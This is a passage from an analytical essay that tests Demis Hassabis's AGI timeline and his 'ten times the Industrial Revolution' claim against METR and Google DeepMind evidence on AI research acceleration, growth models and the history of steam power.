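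Both 2.5 and 3 years fall within the window Hassabis gave in October, from October 2028 to October 2029. Nothing he has said suggests he made this calculation. The calculation also works only if his five years assumed a constant pace. If he had already allowed for AI making researchers faster, shortening the five years again would count the same speed-up twice. He probably had allowed for some of it, since he was talking about more productive engineers a month later.

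### Chips, slow experiments and harder ideas

The sum also assumes that all of the remaining work speeds up together, and some of it may not. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has analysed how much faster AI makes researchers at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He points out that if the parts of the job other than coding are a strict bottleneck, they limit the total gain, however fast the coding gets. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and an agent makes that five times faster, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.7 times as much. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output.

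Computing power is the bottleneck Hassabis worries about most. Agents can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but if the laboratory has chips for only ten, the other ninety have to wait. The extra ideas still have some value because researchers can pick the best ten from a longer list, but picking well takes the kind of judgement that Hassabis says AI lacks. A commenter on Kwa's analysis described a similar pattern in product development, where their team could test more ideas more cheaply but found good ones about as often as before.

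Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months no matter who wrote the code, and experiments outside computing often take longer. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, drew on 15 million Gemini interactions and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 40 hours, that is like working about 1.2 times as fast. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall draws the same contrast in a Scientific American article on the study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

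This limits AI research less than biology, because most AI experiments run on computers. Robotics is the exception, because engineers have to test robots on real objects in real time. If AGI has to include working robots, the robotics work will probably speed up least.

The last obstacle is that ideas tend to get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Codreanu and colleagues cite this as a concern about science in general. The best-known example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors calculated in 2020 that each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies kept chips improving at a steady rate by hiring more researchers.

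The same could happen to AI. Suppose that AGI is five steps away, that the first takes a year, and that each step needs twice as much research as the one before. If the pace of research doubled every year, each step would still take a year, and AGI would still take five. AI would be doing much more research without bringing the date forward. The loop brings AGI closer only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

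### Google DeepMind's two answers

The laboratory Hassabis ran until August has looked for a speed-up in its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a better model. It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

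*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

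The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, with developers reviewing the output. If writing code had been the laboratory's main constraint, a threefold rise in that share should have shown up in its capability index. Google also reported that agents and developers together had finished a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. But moving old code to a new system has a clear endpoint, and companies naturally publicise their best cases.

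The 88 per cent figure measures how often people were involved, not how long they took, so a change that someone steered for five minutes counts the same as one that took all day. AI could make engineers several times faster without lowering it. But the figure does rule out the strong form of self-improvement at Google DeepMind in October, in which a system improves without people.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) lists them as Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October,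 and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November. Kavukcuoglu added that people always supervised the self-improvement process.

The contradiction is partly a matter of wording, because both articles explain the term as AI helping people to develop its successors, which Hassabis had called soft self-improvement. AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster. If Gemini's next improvements were harder to find than the last ones, the capability index would have flattened without AI's help, and AI would be partly responsible for its steady rise. Alternatively, the laboratory may have sped up after finishing its analysis of Argon.

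The four releases can't show whether AI is speeding up research, because a company can also release models more often by splitting one generation into several versions or by shipping smaller improvements sooner. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much faster the work was going, and he was talking about his own products. The October finding includes measurements, but Google had an interest there too. The analysis appears in the loss-of-control section of a safety report, where a finding of rapid acceleration would have raised awkward questions about releasing the model. The October finding still deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's account, because outsiders can at least dispute its numbers.

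### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from another laboratory, Anthropic, where METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

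METR relied on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The research group Epoch AI devised the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR found that Anthropic's best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the result to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall estimate of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, allows for this uncertainty.

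Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. A one-off jump worth a year of progress would shorten a five-year forecast to four years, whereas a doubled rate would keep saving time every month.

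*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, such as from buying more chips, did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the extra 0.9 is simply split in that proportion, AI would account for about 0.7, and Anthropic without AI would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

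METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for dating AGI, but also the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence might therefore not prove the case even if readers could see it.

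*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the redacted public version of an earlier Anthropic risk report, written in August, with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two.

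A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

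Mowshowitz thinks none of this should have surprised anyone. Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier had been a speed-up of at least 1.5, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but METR could measure the trend for only about a year, with a wide margin of error, and the extrapolation extends it into a period when the easiest work to automate will already have been automated.

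### Why the laboratories report different speeds

Google DeepMind and Anthropic may both be right about themselves. They use different models and organise their research differently, and Anthropic may have had better coding agents. The Decoder reports that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of Gemini, which hints at this. If better coding agents explain the difference, it may not last, because a laboratory can catch up on tools much faster than it can build a data centre.

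They also measured different things. Google's headline finding is about the whole research process, while METR's is about well-specified tasks (those with a clear right answer), where models improve fastest. Reports can easily omit this qualification. AP (2026), for example, said only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Points on an index also don't represent a fixed amount of improvement. If moving from 150 to 160 takes less real improvement than moving from 140 to 150 did, scores will rise faster even though research hasn't sped up. Google's steady line could likewise hide a real speed-up if later points take more improvement than earlier ones. Nobody outside the two companies can put both sets of models on one scale to check.

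OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) shows that "faster research" can mean many things. OpenAI looked at how much its staff use agents, where researchers spend their time, how many lines of code they change, how many experiments they run and how its models score on a capability index. The earlier measures can grow very quickly while the capability score barely changes. For example, agents tend to write long-winded code, and many of the extra experiments may be ones that nobody would have bothered to run before. Only the capability score is of much use in predicting when AGI will arrive.

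### Moving the Seoul date

If Google DeepMind's October finding holds for the whole field, there is no reason to move the date from April 2031, five years after the speech. The timing of Hassabis's latest forecast is then odd, because he shortened his timeline to two or three years in the same month that his own company reported no significant acceleration. He may have been thinking of other laboratories or expecting a later speed-up. The missing abilities may also have looked easier to achieve for reasons unrelated to the speed of research. Kavukcuoglu's remark points to an earlier date, but it includes no number for estimating how much earlier.

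METR's estimate has a number, but people can easily misapply it. The doubling is relative to the period that ended in October 2025, and Hassabis spoke in Seoul six months after that. Much of the acceleration had therefore probably happened before he made his forecast. What it does to his date depends on which pace he had in mind. If he was thinking of five years at the old pace, and the new one applied from the day he spoke, the dates come out as follows:

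| Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Time needed | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 5 years | April 2031 |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 3.8 years | March 2030 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 3.6 years | November 2029 |
| 1.9 (METR's main measurement) | 2.6 years | December 2028 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 1.7 years | December 2027 |

If Hassabis had the pace of April 2026 in mind, his forecast already reflects the speed-up to that point, so METR's estimate alone doesn't change his date. Only further acceleration would change it. METR gives some reason to expect that, because AI's share of the speed-up seems to have grown since late 2025 and there is no obvious bottleneck.

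Hassabis also never said that Google would build AGI, so his forecast comes true if any laboratory builds it by April 2031. The fastest laboratory therefore matters most, and the evidence from Anthropic counts for more than the evidence from Google DeepMind, even though Hassabis knows Google DeepMind far better.

The biggest uncertainty is whether AI is speeding up the work that AGI still requires. Hassabis gives even odds that AGI needs another big idea, and AI's improvement on well-specified tasks may not bring that idea much closer. Suppose two of the five years are needed for work that AI can't speed up, such as finding a way for models to keep learning. If the pace of the other three years' work doubles after one year, the total is 1 + 2/2 + 2 = 4 years, and AGI arrives in April 2030. That is a year before his deadline, but six months too late for his October forecast.

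## How big "ten times the Industrial Revolution" would be

Hassabis changed his predicted date for AGI several times between January 2025 and October 2026, but he kept giving the same figures for its impact.

### The same two tens since 2025

Hassabis was already using these figures in July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Discussing jobs, he said society would find this change harder than earlier ones because it would have "probably 10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution had, but 10 times faster". He said it would take 10 years instead of 100, and that the greater impact and speed together made it "like a 100X".

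A few weeks later Hassabis told the Guardian that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution "and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). He called a hundredfold "probably an underestimate to be honest" in the Stanford talk that McDowell published. Two months after that talk, Hassabis wrote in his essay on regulation that the impact would be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

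Hassabis first called the figure too low and later put "perhaps" in front of it, without changing it. AI improved a lot between July 2025 and July 2026, and an estimate based on data would probably have changed too. He told the Stanford audience that a hundredfold was probably enough for people to try to comprehend, which suggests that he chose the number partly for its effect on listeners.

Hassabis has never attached an economic measure to the claim. The essay compares AGI to electricity and fire and describes a possible future in which resources no longer limit human progress, but it gives no figure for income or output. The calculations below, which are not his, show what the claim would mean if it were about output per head, the inflation-adjusted value of everything a country produces divided by its population.

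### What industrialisation did to British output

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, gives figures for British growth. From 1252 to 1652, output per head grew by about 0.07 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly a thousand years. Growth then rose to about 1.02 per cent a year by 1850 and stayed there until 1913. At that rate, output per head doubles in 68 years.

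Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, places the change in England within about 50 years of 1800. He finds that growth in efficiency, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and land, rose from close to zero to almost 1 per cent a year. He also says the Industrial Revolution has defied simple economic explanation, so Hassabis is comparing AGI to an event that economists still don't fully understand.

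If growth began the century near the old rate and ended it near the new one, it would have averaged somewhere between the two. A doubling of output per head over 100 years, or about 0.7 per cent a year, is a reasonable round figure for one Industrial Revolution.

### Three ways to multiply by ten

"Ten times faster" is the easier part to quantify. If output per head doubles in 10 years instead of 100, it grows by about 7 per cent a year. That would match the Industrial Revolution's impact in a tenth of the time, but Hassabis also says the impact will be ten times greater.

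One way to account for the tenfold impact is to multiply the absolute gain by ten. Suppose British output per head started at 100 and rose to 200 over the century. Ten times that gain is 1,000, which would take output to 1,100, or 11 times its starting level. Reaching that level in ten years would take growth of about 27 per cent a year.

Another way is to multiply the proportional change. Britain doubled its output per head once, so ten times as much change would be ten doublings. Over a decade, output per head would double every year and end up 1,024 times as large. The Decoder seems to have read the claim this way, since its headline about the April podcast described ten industrial revolutions compressed into a decade.

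The last column of the table uses the faster British growth of 1850 to 1913 for the whole century instead of 0.7 per cent.

| What happens in ten years | Output per head after ten years | Growth per year | With a British century at 1.02 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Industrial Revolution | 2 times | 7% | 2.8 times, 11% a year |
| Ten times the absolute gain | 11 times | 27% | 19 times, 34% a year |
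| Ten times the proportional change | 1,024 times | 100% | about 25,500 times, 176% a year |

Hassabis's "100X" rules out the mildest of these, a doubling in ten years, because that is only ten times as fast as a doubling in a hundred. It fits the other two, because an elevenfold rise gives an average yearly gain 100 times Britain's, and ten doublings in a decade are 100 times as frequent as one in a century.

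A thousandfold rise is very hard to believe. The United States produces about $90,000 per person a year, which would become about $92 million. If the whole world grew this much and energy use kept pace, humanity's energy use would rise from about 20 terawatts to 20,000, more than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Output doesn't have to rise in step with energy use, and Hassabis told the Stanford audience that people would use the resources of the solar system. But he gave that 10, 20 or 30 years, and a thousandfold rise would need most of that to happen within the first ten.

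Growth of 7 per cent a year is much less unusual. South Korea's output per head grew at roughly that pace from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s, so older members of Hassabis's Seoul audience had seen it double several times. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Clancy, the economist Tamay Besiroglu cites this kind of catch-up growth as a precedent for very fast growth. But Korea could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, whereas the richest countries would also need AI to invent new ones.

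The comparison with Britain also makes "ten times faster" sound more dramatic than it is. At 2 per cent a year, a normal rate for the United States, output per head doubles in 35 years, compared with the century it took in Britain. Growth of 7 per cent would be ten times Britain's rate then, but only three and a half times today's.

Clancy's figures show growth speeding up about 15-fold, but Clancy thinks it is misleading to treat this as a precedent for another tenfold acceleration, as some people do. Ten times the pre-industrial average was only 0.7 per cent, and single years with that much growth were fairly common, while years with ten times today's average are much rarer. Clancy instead compares the acceleration with the typical size of year-to-year swings in growth. By that measure, an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution would lift growth in today's richest economies to about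 2.8 per cent a year.

Clancy is right that a ratio means little when the starting point is almost zero. But the size of past swings only shows how unusual an acceleration would look, not what a new technology can do. Even by this cautious measure, ten such accelerations would add about 8 percentage points, raising growth from 2 per cent a year to about 10 per cent.

### How growth could explode

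According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, Tom Davidson, who wrote an influential report on explosive growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu all define it as growth of about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the world economy doubles every two to three years. This is close to the 27 per cent a year needed for an elevenfold rise in a decade.

The usual starting point is an equation for output:

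Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. A is technology, or how much an economy gets out of its capital and labour. The exponent α is usually about a third. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only about 26 per cent, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Raising output by another 26 per cent takes twice as many extra machines as the first increase did, so a country can't get rich quickly just by accumulating them.

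Suppose AI can do all the work that people do. Chips and robots are capital, and a country can make more of them, so labour no longer limits output. The equation becomes Y = A × K, so doubling capital doubles output. The growth rate is the share of output that the country invests, multiplied by A, minus the share of capital that wears out each year.

If a country invests 25 per cent of its output, gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, its economy grows by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5 per cent a year. If AI raises output to $1.20 per dollar of capital, growth rises to 25 per cent. Growth that fast therefore requires machines that replace labour and also earn back their cost quickly.

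Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, get explosive growth from a similar model, of the kind they teach undergraduates. They answer the title's question with "Probably not", but stress that nothing in standard growth theory rules out growth of 10 per cent or more.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add research to the argument. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much using existing ideas. If some of the workers are researchers, they also find more new ideas, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In rich countries it no longer makes growth speed up, because people don't have more children when output rises. With AI, a bigger economy can buy more chips to run more AI workers and researchers, and so grow even faster.

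A simple version makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = g × Y^b

Here g is the growth rate at the start, Y is output compared with its starting level, and b measures the strength of the feedback. With b at 0.5, growth doubles each time output quadruples. If growth starts at 3 per cent, the equation gives infinite output after 67 years, though some physical limit would stop the process before then. After ten years, output is only 38 per cent higher, compared with 35 per cent if growth had stayed at 3 per cent. Feedback of this strength is far too weak to produce the change Hassabis forecasts within a decade, unless something else raises growth first.

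Erdil and Besiroglu identify two possible causes of explosive growth. An AI workforce can expand very fast, because copying a trained AI worker takes only more chips. Automating many tasks within a few years would also produce a burst of output. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and conclude that none of them decisively rules out explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of their paper puts the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even, provided that someone builds AI able to replace human labour broadly. Hassabis expects the change he forecasts to happen within a decade.

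*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the Industrial Revolution took off because new technology freed production from its dependence on land, as when coal replaced firewood. It suggests that AI could similarly free production from its dependence on human labour, but says that current data reveal little about how close this is. The biggest uncertainty is how much human labour goes into making AI itself. If people still do much of the work of building chip factories and power stations, the AI workforce can grow only as fast as people can build them.

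*We Won't Be Missed* argues that under AGI, the economy eventually automates every task essential to growth, and output then rises in proportion to computing power. Over ten years, the thousandfold rise would therefore require the economy's computing power to double every year, and the elevenfold rise would require it to grow by 27 per cent a year. The chapter is about the long run, so it doesn't show how soon an economy could reach that state.

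### Why slow tasks could hold growth back

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the main argument on the other side, which is that slow tasks hold back the rest of the economy, as they do in AI research. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

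The following equation captures the argument:

Y = [s × X^ρ + (1 − s) × Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here, s is the share of tasks that AI takes over, X is how much work AI does on those tasks, and Z is how much work is done on the others. ρ (rho) describes how easily one kind of task can replace the other. When ρ is negative, output requires both kinds, and the more negative it is, the more a shortage of either kind reduces output.

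Let X and Z both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI then makes its tasks so cheap that X is practically infinite, X^ρ falls to zero when ρ is negative, and output rises to (1 − s)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −1 and half of all tasks automated, output only doubles, even though the supply of the automated half is infinite. If ρ were zero or above, output would be infinite too. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is about the value of ρ and how many tasks AI will leave to people.

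The equation also shows how much automation each version of the ten-times claim would take:

| Rise in output | Tasks that must become practically free, with ρ at −1 | With ρ at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 94% |
| 11 times | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1,024 times | 99.9% | all but about one part in a trillion |

These shares are somewhat too high, because people whose tasks disappear can move to the remaining ones and get more of those done. But if tasks depend on each other, most of the gain still comes from automating the last few per cent of them.

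Jones (2026) also concludes, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone, so the large gains come late. The historical evidence supports this. According to Conversable Economist, American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would add only about 2 per cent to output.

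Jones also estimates that output would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which accounts for about half of the economy's inputs. The calculation is only illustrative and depends heavily on its assumptions. The 19 per cent figure assumes that ρ in the equation above is −4. If ρ is −1, output would rise by 100 per cent, which is still far short of an elevenfold rise.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti forecast even slower change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their work AI makes output 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. They fitted their model to American data since the 1950s, when machines took over one task at a time and people did the rest. This is a sensible way to forecast if automation continues this way, but a weak guide to a system that can do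 every kind of thinking people can.

Hassabis's definition of AGI removes many of the weak links by assumption. Jones notes that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, but an AGI could do that too. Even so, it couldn't create more land, make cells divide faster or force a parliament to vote. Without good robots, physical work would also remain a limit. These limits make a thousandfold rise in a decade almost impossible, but they don't obviously rule out growth of 7 per cent a year.

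### What economists expect

Some widely quoted estimates are much smaller still. Karger and colleagues summarise one from 2024 by Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics that year. He estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1 per cent over a decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the savings on each task. He thought most of the tasks exposed to AI were of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both.

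The method still works, but the 2024 inputs are out of date. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applied it to newer experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Each year of progress in AI cut the time a task took by another 8 per cent. With these inputs, productivity would rise by about 20 per cent over a decade, which is nearly 30 times Acemoglu's figure but much less than a doubling. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that gains measured in a few office jobs carry over to other exposed work, or too low, because it leaves out any acceleration of research.

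Moll and Imas wrote in September 2026, when AI's progress was much harder to dismiss. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding. Yet they consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. The post gives their personal views, but Alex Imas is the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and he expects much less growth than most versions of Hassabis's claim would require.

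They say double-digit growth would need five things at once. AI would have to automate work quickly throughout the economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, although spending tends to shift towards whatever stays scarce. Buyers would have to be able to afford all the extra output, and firms would have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyber incidents could not destroy much of the gain. AI would also have to automate research and speed up technological progress explosively.

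Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country even though the number sounds small. By the same arithmetic, their supposedly cautious baseline would produce roughly as much growth in 15 or 16 years as Britain had in a century of the Industrial Revolution, which is more than six times as fast.

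Many people in the AI industry expect more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who suggests growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises planning for the economy to double in the 2030s. They take Douglas to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, as in the most extreme version of Hassabis's claim. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per head will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would lose if it grew by 27 per cent in any one of those years, but not if it grew by 7 per cent.

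The best survey evidence comes from Karger and colleagues, who published their results in March 2026. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and members of the public how fast total American output would grow. The median answer in every group was 2.5 per cent a year, a little above official projections.

They then asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. This resembles AGI as Hassabis defines it, though it doesn't require AI to have every human ability. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. At that rate, output rises by 41 per cent in a decade and takes 20 years to double.

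This forecast seems low. The scenario specified that machines could do most physical and mental work as cheaply and reliably as people, so adding more machines should greatly increase output within 20 years. The economists may have expected laws and habits to delay adoption, which the survey explicitly allowed for, or may not have fully believed the premise. They also disagreed far more about this scenario than about their ordinary forecasts, with answers spread widely around the median.

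### Are economists taking AGI seriously?

Hassabis would probably see these answers as proof of his complaint. "My economist friends, I feel, are still not taking this seriously enough," he told Axios in May 2026. At Stanford he said he was astounded by how sceptical they were, and described them asking where AI shows up in output. Instead of offering evidence, he repeated his forecast that AI would be ten times the Industrial Revolution and said they should start planning for it.

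The survey supports part of his complaint. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance and a moderate one 47 per cent, while Hassabis gives AGI a "very good chance" within five years. The economists also answered before the mathematical results of mid-2026, which might have changed their minds.

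But Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. Persuading economists that AGI is near would therefore not be enough to make them accept the ten-times claim. Hassabis would also have to explain why the slow tasks won't hold back the rest, which he has not done in public.

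Cunningham (2026), an economist, thinks that if AGI arrived "things would go bananas", and wonders how much of the dispute comes from people defining AGI differently. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economy will transform when AI agents can coordinate well enough with each other, and that tests of a single agent don't measure this. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, prominent AI researchers and economists signed a letter in July warning of massive job losses from AI, but Hassabis did not sign it.

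At Stanford he also called for a new John Maynard Keynes to work out the economics of abundance. In 1930, during a depression, Keynes boldly predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. His forecast has held up well, but even an eightfold rise over 100 years requires growth of only 2.1 per cent a year. Hassabis added that AGI would bring the first non-zero-sum world in human history, in which people can gain without others losing. The Industrial Revolution had already made much of that possible, as Britain's output per head nearly doubled between 1850 and 1913.

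### What output leaves out

Hassabis talks more about curing diseases than about output, so economic growth may not be what he has in mind. Health and output are related, and Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* shows that people in countries with higher output per head live longer, lose fewer babies and are more satisfied with their lives. But output counts mainly what people pay for, and some of AI's largest benefits may be cheap or free.

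AlphaFold is a good example. Google DeepMind gave away the predicted structures of about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis told the Stanford audience that three million researchers in 190 countries use them. Working out that many structures by experiment would have been extremely expensive. Because the database is free, it adds almost nothing to measured output until someone sells a drug or a crop that depends on it.

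The ten-times claim could come true in health even if economic growth stayed modest. Life expectancy in England rose by only a few years between 1750 and 1850, partly because the new industrial cities were unhealthy. Ten times that gain would be several decades. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that this could matter more than growth. A cheap cure could even reduce measured output for a while, if patients stopped paying for years of treatment.

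Output also doesn't measure how the gains are distributed. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed expected the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 per cent of all wealth by 2050. Karger and colleagues also describe a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year after AGI while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. That economy would pass most tests of explosive growth, but many people in it would be poorer. They would also lose bargaining power, because strikes would achieve little if machines could do the work.

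Changes in institutions are even harder to measure. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects people to spend a long time rebuilding all of their institutions, which he calls the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. A country could reorganise its schools, courts and army around AI within a decade without much change in its growth rate. Hassabis may have this kind of change in mind, but nobody could tell whether its impact was ten times that of the Industrial Revolution or only three times.

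The same technology could also kill more people than any factory ever did. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis declined to put a number on the probability that humanity destroys itself, but said it was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He worries about people misusing AI and about systems escaping human control, and considers both risks equally important.

Jones points out that weak links make this worse. When every task in an economy depends on the others, using AI to improve one gains little, but using AI to break one, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory, can do a great deal of damage. AI needs to be superhuman at only one thing, such as software, to do this, so the harm could come long before the growth.

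## How fast a new technology changes an economy

"Ten times faster" is easier to test than "ten times greater", because economic historians have measured how long earlier technologies took to change an economy. Four things have to happen in the decade that Hassabis allows: someone invents the technology, a few people start to use it, firms reorganise their work around it, and output per worker rises enough to show up in statistics. Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion. Steam and electricity both spread slowly, for different reasons.

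### Eighty years for steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated how much steam power, including railways, added to the yearly growth of output per worker in Britain:

| Period | Added by steam, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
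| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

The steam engine, the most famous machine of the Industrial Revolution, therefore added almost nothing to growth before 1830. Crafts calculates the contribution of extra engines in the table by multiplying engines' share of national income by the growth in horsepower per worker. Between 1800 and 1830 horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but engines accounted for only 0.4 per cent of national income, so the extra engines added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. A technology can spread quickly for decades and hardly affect growth while it is still a small part of the economy.

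Steam power spread slowly at first because early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water wheels remained cheaper for many jobs. Steam caught up with water as a source of power only in 1830. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers invented a stronger boiler in the early 1840s, which made high-pressure engines worthwhile in mills, and by 1870 the cost had fallen to £8. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

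Crafts leaves out indirect gains, such as the trade that steamships made possible. He thinks most of those came after 1850, so including them would make steam's main effect look even later. Steam was also only part of the Industrial Revolution. Inventors originally developed the main advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power.

### Forty years for electricity

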